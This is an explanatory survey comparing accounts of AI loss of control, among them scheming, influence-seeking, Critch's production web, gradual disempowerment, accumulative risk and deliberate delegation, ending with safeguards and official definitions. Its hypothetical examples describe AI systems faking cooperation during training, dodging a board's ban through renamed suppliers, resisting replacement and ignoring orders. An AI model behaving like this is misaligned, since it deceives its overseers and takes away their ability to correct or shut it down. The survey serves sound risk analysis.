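| Account | Optimisation target | One system or many? | Does it need deception? | How fast does control go? | What would prevent it? |
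|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded optimisation | A fixed, incomplete objective | One can be enough | No, though deception may help | Often suddenly | Limits in the objective, or a system that accepts correction |
| Scheming | Reward in training, as a means to a later goal | One model can be enough | Yes | After a hidden build-up, perhaps suddenly | Finding hidden goals, or training that discourages them |
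| Drift towards measurable targets | Profit, reported crime and similar figures | Many | Not at first | Slowly, with no clear turning point | Better measures, and people able to judge them |
| Influence-seeking systems | Influence, whatever it is for | Usually many | Usually | Slowly, then suddenly | Tests that systems can't game, and less reliance on automation |
| Production web | Output in each industry | Many companies | No | Over years, or in about one | Less competitive pressure, as well as safer systems |
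| Gradual disempowerment | Success in economic, political and cultural competition | Many | No | Slowly | Protecting people's influence across society |
| Accumulative risk | No particular target | Many | No, though people may use AI to deceive | Slow weakening, then collapse | Monitoring, and services that can survive shocks |
| Deliberate delegation | Whatever people ask for | Either | No | As fast as people hand over decisions | Keeping the handover reversible |

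### Scheming

A scheming AI performs well in training so that it, or other AI systems, can gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out three conditions for scheming. The model must understand that it is in training and what the training rewards. It must care about what happens after the period over which training rewards it. It must also expect that scoring well now will bring more power later, for example because its developers will leave its goals alone.

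Suppose a model wants to publish as many scientific papers as possible, but its developers are training it to answer customers' questions. It answers as a helpful model would because the developers would change it if it answered badly. It starts pursuing its own goal only when people trust it with a research budget and have stopped checking its work.

Carlsmith gives a probability of about 25 per cent that a goal-directed model of slightly more than human ability would scheme, if developers trained it on long, real-world tasks with ordinary methods and it understood its situation. He also gives reasons why a model might not scheme. Training might keep changing the model's goals even while it pretended to cooperate, so pretending might not protect them. Scheming also takes extra planning, which could lower the model's scores, and developers could increase this effect by giving models less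 time to think.

Unbounded optimisation contributes to scheming but isn't necessary for it. Suppose a model can achieve 10 units of its goal by pursuing it openly now, or hide the goal and wait for a 5 per cent chance of enough power to achieve 1,000. Waiting is worth 50 units on average, so it waits. If it had no use for more than 100 units, waiting would be worth only 5, and it would do better to act now. Even then, it would scheme if its chance of success were above 10 per cent. A maximiser that didn't understand its own training could also do great damage without scheming.

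### Measurable targets and the pursuit of influence

Christiano's blog post *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two scenarios. The slower one arises because trial and error works best on goals people can measure quickly. An AI can test thousands of messages to find which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to a society he wants to live in. As AI improves, organisations therefore get much better at raising their measured results but only a little better at achieving the goals those results are meant to represent.

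A police force, for instance, might first reduce complaints by preventing crime, then by hiding its failures, and eventually by intimidating people who complain. People would notice some of this and improve the measures. But Christiano expects this work to become too complicated for people, who would hand it to AI systems that also pursued something measurable. Many people really would get richer for a while, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

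This account is the most similar to the unbounded-optimisation argument because it applies steps 1 and 2 to a whole society. It also depends on relentless optimisation, but the optimisation comes from institutions that keep adopting whatever improves their figures. Each AI system might do only what its users asked. The account's weak point is its assumption that measurement will keep falling further behind. Governments already survey victims to check police records of crime, and AI could make such checks cheaper as well as making the figures easier to manipulate.

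In the faster scenario, developers keep whichever systems score well in training, and a system that seeks influence will score well because good performance gets it put to use. Rewarding systems that seem trustworthy doesn't remove the influence-seekers, since seeming trustworthy then becomes the best way to gain influence. People come to rely on automation so heavily that they couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off such a failure, and the influence-seeking systems would no longer have a reason to cooperate. People could also lose control quietly, for example when a general gives an order and the machines ignore it.

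Christiano's account of influence-seeking overlaps with scheming, but he doesn't tie it to the details of training. Influence-seeking could also arise among many interacting programs in an automated economy. Unbounded optimisation contributes to the risk but isn't required, since influence helps with limited goals too. Systems that never stop expanding will still tend to outgrow those that do. One doubt about the general collapse that ends this account is that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from it, and so would have a reason to prevent it.

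### Automated companies with no single culprit

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines software that can do managers' jobs spreading through every industry because companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, since they negotiate faster than people can. Together they become a "production web" that can mine, build and repair everything it needs without outside help.

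People have little reason to object at first. Goods are cheap, and the workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. Regulators can't follow the companies' dealings, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. By the time people agree that something is wrong, no one can stop the companies, because they are too well defended and people depend on them too much for basic needs. The companies then use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't. In Critch's fastest version, they begin covering the Earth's surface with factories early in the second year.

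Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that keep pace, and the outcome is the same each time. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to divert one member. Shutting down one dangerous company would similarly leave room for another to take its place.

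Markets can exert optimisation pressure in this way even if no AI in them is a maximiser. Suppose 1 per cent of an industry's output comes from companies that cut every corner the law allows, and that these companies grow by 20 per cent a year while the rest grow by 5 per cent. After 35 years the corner-cutters produce more than half of the output. The production web therefore depends on unbounded optimisation by the market as a whole, but doesn't require it of any single company or AI. The same pressure can work in people's favour, because careful companies would take over if the law made cutting corners unprofitable.

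Critch's story needs an explanation of why the companies' owners benefit so little. An automated company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be as efficient as any other and still spend its profits as the shareholders wished. Critch answers that the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training, which brings back the problem of misaligned systems. But faithful systems wouldn't remove the danger entirely, because each company's shareholders might gain from pollution that harmed everyone.

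### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, employers would have less reason to pay people and governments less reason to listen to them. Some oil-funded states already show a mild form of this, since a government that doesn't depend on taxes can more easily ignore its citizens.

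Wages have made up about 60 per cent of the US economy for over a century. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers get 60. If automation raises output to 1,000 and workers' share falls to 12 per cent, they get 120. They are twice as rich, but they have much less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a case of absolute disempowerment, workers' share falls to 3 per cent, so they get only 30 and, without other income, may struggle to afford land and energy that machines also use.

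Obvious remedies can make things worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Culture could change in a similar way. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and kept many of them company, ideas that were bad for people could spread without people passing them on.

In this account, people can lose control even if no AI deceives anyone or seeks power, and even if every system does exactly what its users ask. Unbounded optimisation is only a contributing factor. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to pursue harmful incentives, such as the profits from addictive media, more effectively than people do. But the main mechanism is that institutions stop needing people, and this would work just as well with AI systems that had limited goals and stopped when told to.

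Retired people are a partial counterexample, since they do little paid work but have a good deal of political power in many democracies. However, they live in states that depend on workers, most of whom expect to retire, so their position doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone worked. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the account and other gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A long pause would give governments time to find out which protections work.

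### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some event makes it collapse. Unbounded optimisation is essential to the main example of decisive risk, the paperclip maximiser, but is not part of the accumulative mechanism.

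The accumulative scenario takes place in 2040. Fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, criminals can break into household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust each other fail to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

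This is more dangerous than a run of separate accidents because each failure makes the next more likely. Suppose five essential services each have a 10 per cent chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures are independent, all five fail in one crisis out of 100,000. If instead the power grid has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and each of the other four has a 50 per cent chance once those before it have failed, all five fail in one crisis out of 160.

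Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can become global, but societies recovered from it, so it does little to show that a collapse would be permanent.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment as one category. Both are slow and involve many systems, but power grids and markets stop working in Kasirzadeh's scenario, while in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, they may work better than ever but serve purposes other than people's. Spare generators would help with the first outcome but not with the second, in which governments no longer need their people.

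### Deliberate delegation

People might also hand over control knowingly. An organisation finds that an AI makes better decisions than its staff, so it lets the AI decide and asks people to review the results. Because the results are usually good, the reviewers stop looking closely. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists this kind of over-trust as one way human oversight can fail. Even a conscientious reviewer would need nearly 17 hours to spend one minute on each of 1,000 decisions. Eventually the people who knew how to do the work leave, and the organisation can't go back to making the decisions itself.

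In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers. He thought that people would by then have to rely on these workers, and that the workers could stop anyone who tried to undo the change.

People could also lose control by delegating decisions to AI systems, without any unbounded optimisation and even if the systems have good goals. Delegation counts as losing control only if people can't reverse it. A city that lets an AI run its traffic lights is still in control if it can go back to timers next week. Irreversible delegation is dangerous because the AI might turn out to have bad goals, or later generations might want something different.

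### One company under three accounts

Suppose the board of a washing machine company puts an AI in charge and tells it to increase profit. For two years, costs fall, profit doubles and the board is delighted under unbounded optimisation, scheming and gradual disempowerment alike. Then the directors learn that a cheap new seal leaks a toxic chemical, and they order the AI to stop using it.

If the AI pursues profit without limit, the ban lowers its expected score, so it might buy the same seals from a supplier that sells them under another name, or delay the change while it tries to win the directors over. If it is scheming, profit matters to it only as a way to keep the board's trust, so it obeys at once and accepts the loss. It may "take the money and run", as Christiano puts it, once it controls enough of the company's money and suppliers to manage without the board.

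In the gradual disempowerment account, the AI obeys and conceals nothing. But a rival still uses the cheap seals and charges less, so the company loses customers until the directors lift the ban themselves. The engineers who might have objected no longer work there, and the government is reluctant to intervene because it now gets most of its revenue from automated companies.

| Event | Unlimited pursuit of profit | Scheming | Gradual disempowerment |
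|---|---|---|---|
| The board bans the seal | The AI looks for a way round the ban | The AI obeys while it needs the board | The AI obeys, and rivals take its customers |
| The board replaces the AI | It resists if it expects its successor to earn less | It resists if it expects to succeed | It accepts, and its successor faces the same rivals |
| The AI no longer needs the board | It keeps raising profit | It uses the money for its own goal | It still obeys the board |
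| Most direct remedy | Change the goal | Find the hidden goal | Ban the seal for every company |

### Evidence that would favour one account

The company's first two years show that good results alone aren't enough to distinguish these accounts. A system that pursued a flawed objective without limit would go further as its opportunities grew, whether or not anyone was watching. A schemer would behave well until it thought it could succeed. Testers can separate schemers from systems that merely want reward by honestly offering a reward for revealing bad behaviour. Carlsmith expects reward-seekers to respond to such offers, while a schemer would have a reason to stay hidden. Many of current models' errors are too erratic to fit either pattern.

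The accounts that involve many systems predict changes in society that no test of a single model would detect. Drift towards measurable targets would widen the gap between official figures and independent checks, for example if recorded crime fell while more people said in surveys that they had been victims. Critch's account would gain support if companies kept replacing harmful AI systems with careful ones but the industry as a whole behaved as before. Accumulative risk would appear as AI-related failures that each spread further and took longer to repair than the last.

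Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of major company decisions and of the economy, and how much ordinary democratic methods still influence policy. If people's influence shrank while AI systems kept passing their safety tests, that would favour gradual disempowerment over accounts based on misaligned systems. If automation spread widely but governments remained as responsive to citizens, that would count against gradual disempowerment. To detect excessive delegation, an organisation could switch its AI off for a day and see whether staff could still do the work.

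### What official definitions cover

Official definitions of loss of control fit some of these accounts much better than others. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording covers unbounded optimisation, scheming and influence-seeking systems. It fits gradual disempowerment poorly, because people might be able to shut down any one model but unable to manage if they shut down all of them.

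The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". It says the commonly discussed scenarios require systems that can undermine human control and that do so. Loss of control through deliberate delegation or gradual disempowerment doesn't require either.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) supports this wording because it restricts the term to catastrophic cases. Read literally, though, the definition could also cover the late stages of slow scenarios. A country that couldn't switch off its AI systems without causing a famine would find control extremely costly to regain, even if no system had disobeyed. The definition still leaves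 out an accumulative collapse in which every AI remains under somebody's control.

The 2026 report's structure suggests the narrower reading. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A summary by IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, lists effects on jobs and human autonomy separately, as systemic risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, by contrast, predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions.

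Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some definitions of loss of control include failures that already happen, while others cover only highly advanced AI. Two forecasters might therefore give very different probabilities for "loss of control" but agree about what is likely to happen. Apollo Research proposes three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

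### Safeguards that help under several accounts

Making each AI system safe would help most against unbounded optimisation, scheming and influence-seeking. It would also help with the production web, where Critch thinks people need both safer systems and less competitive pressure. Kulveit and colleagues say that making each system safe wouldn't be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

The ability to run essential services without AI would help under several of the accounts. It would make a takeover less likely, keep a shock from spreading and make delegation easier to reverse, but it wouldn't stop wages from falling. Independent checks on results would also help under more than one account, since they could expose a company's AI that was evading a ban or a police force that was suppressing complaints. International agreements to slow automation would give people more time under every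 account, but they are hard to reach because each country gains by going faster than the others.

Some safeguards conflict. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI to prevent decisive catastrophes, and a network of separate monitors for accumulative ones. A single agency with authority over every powerful AI system might be the best defence against a rogue maximiser, but it would also give the state much more power when, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, the state is losing its reasons to listen to its citizens.
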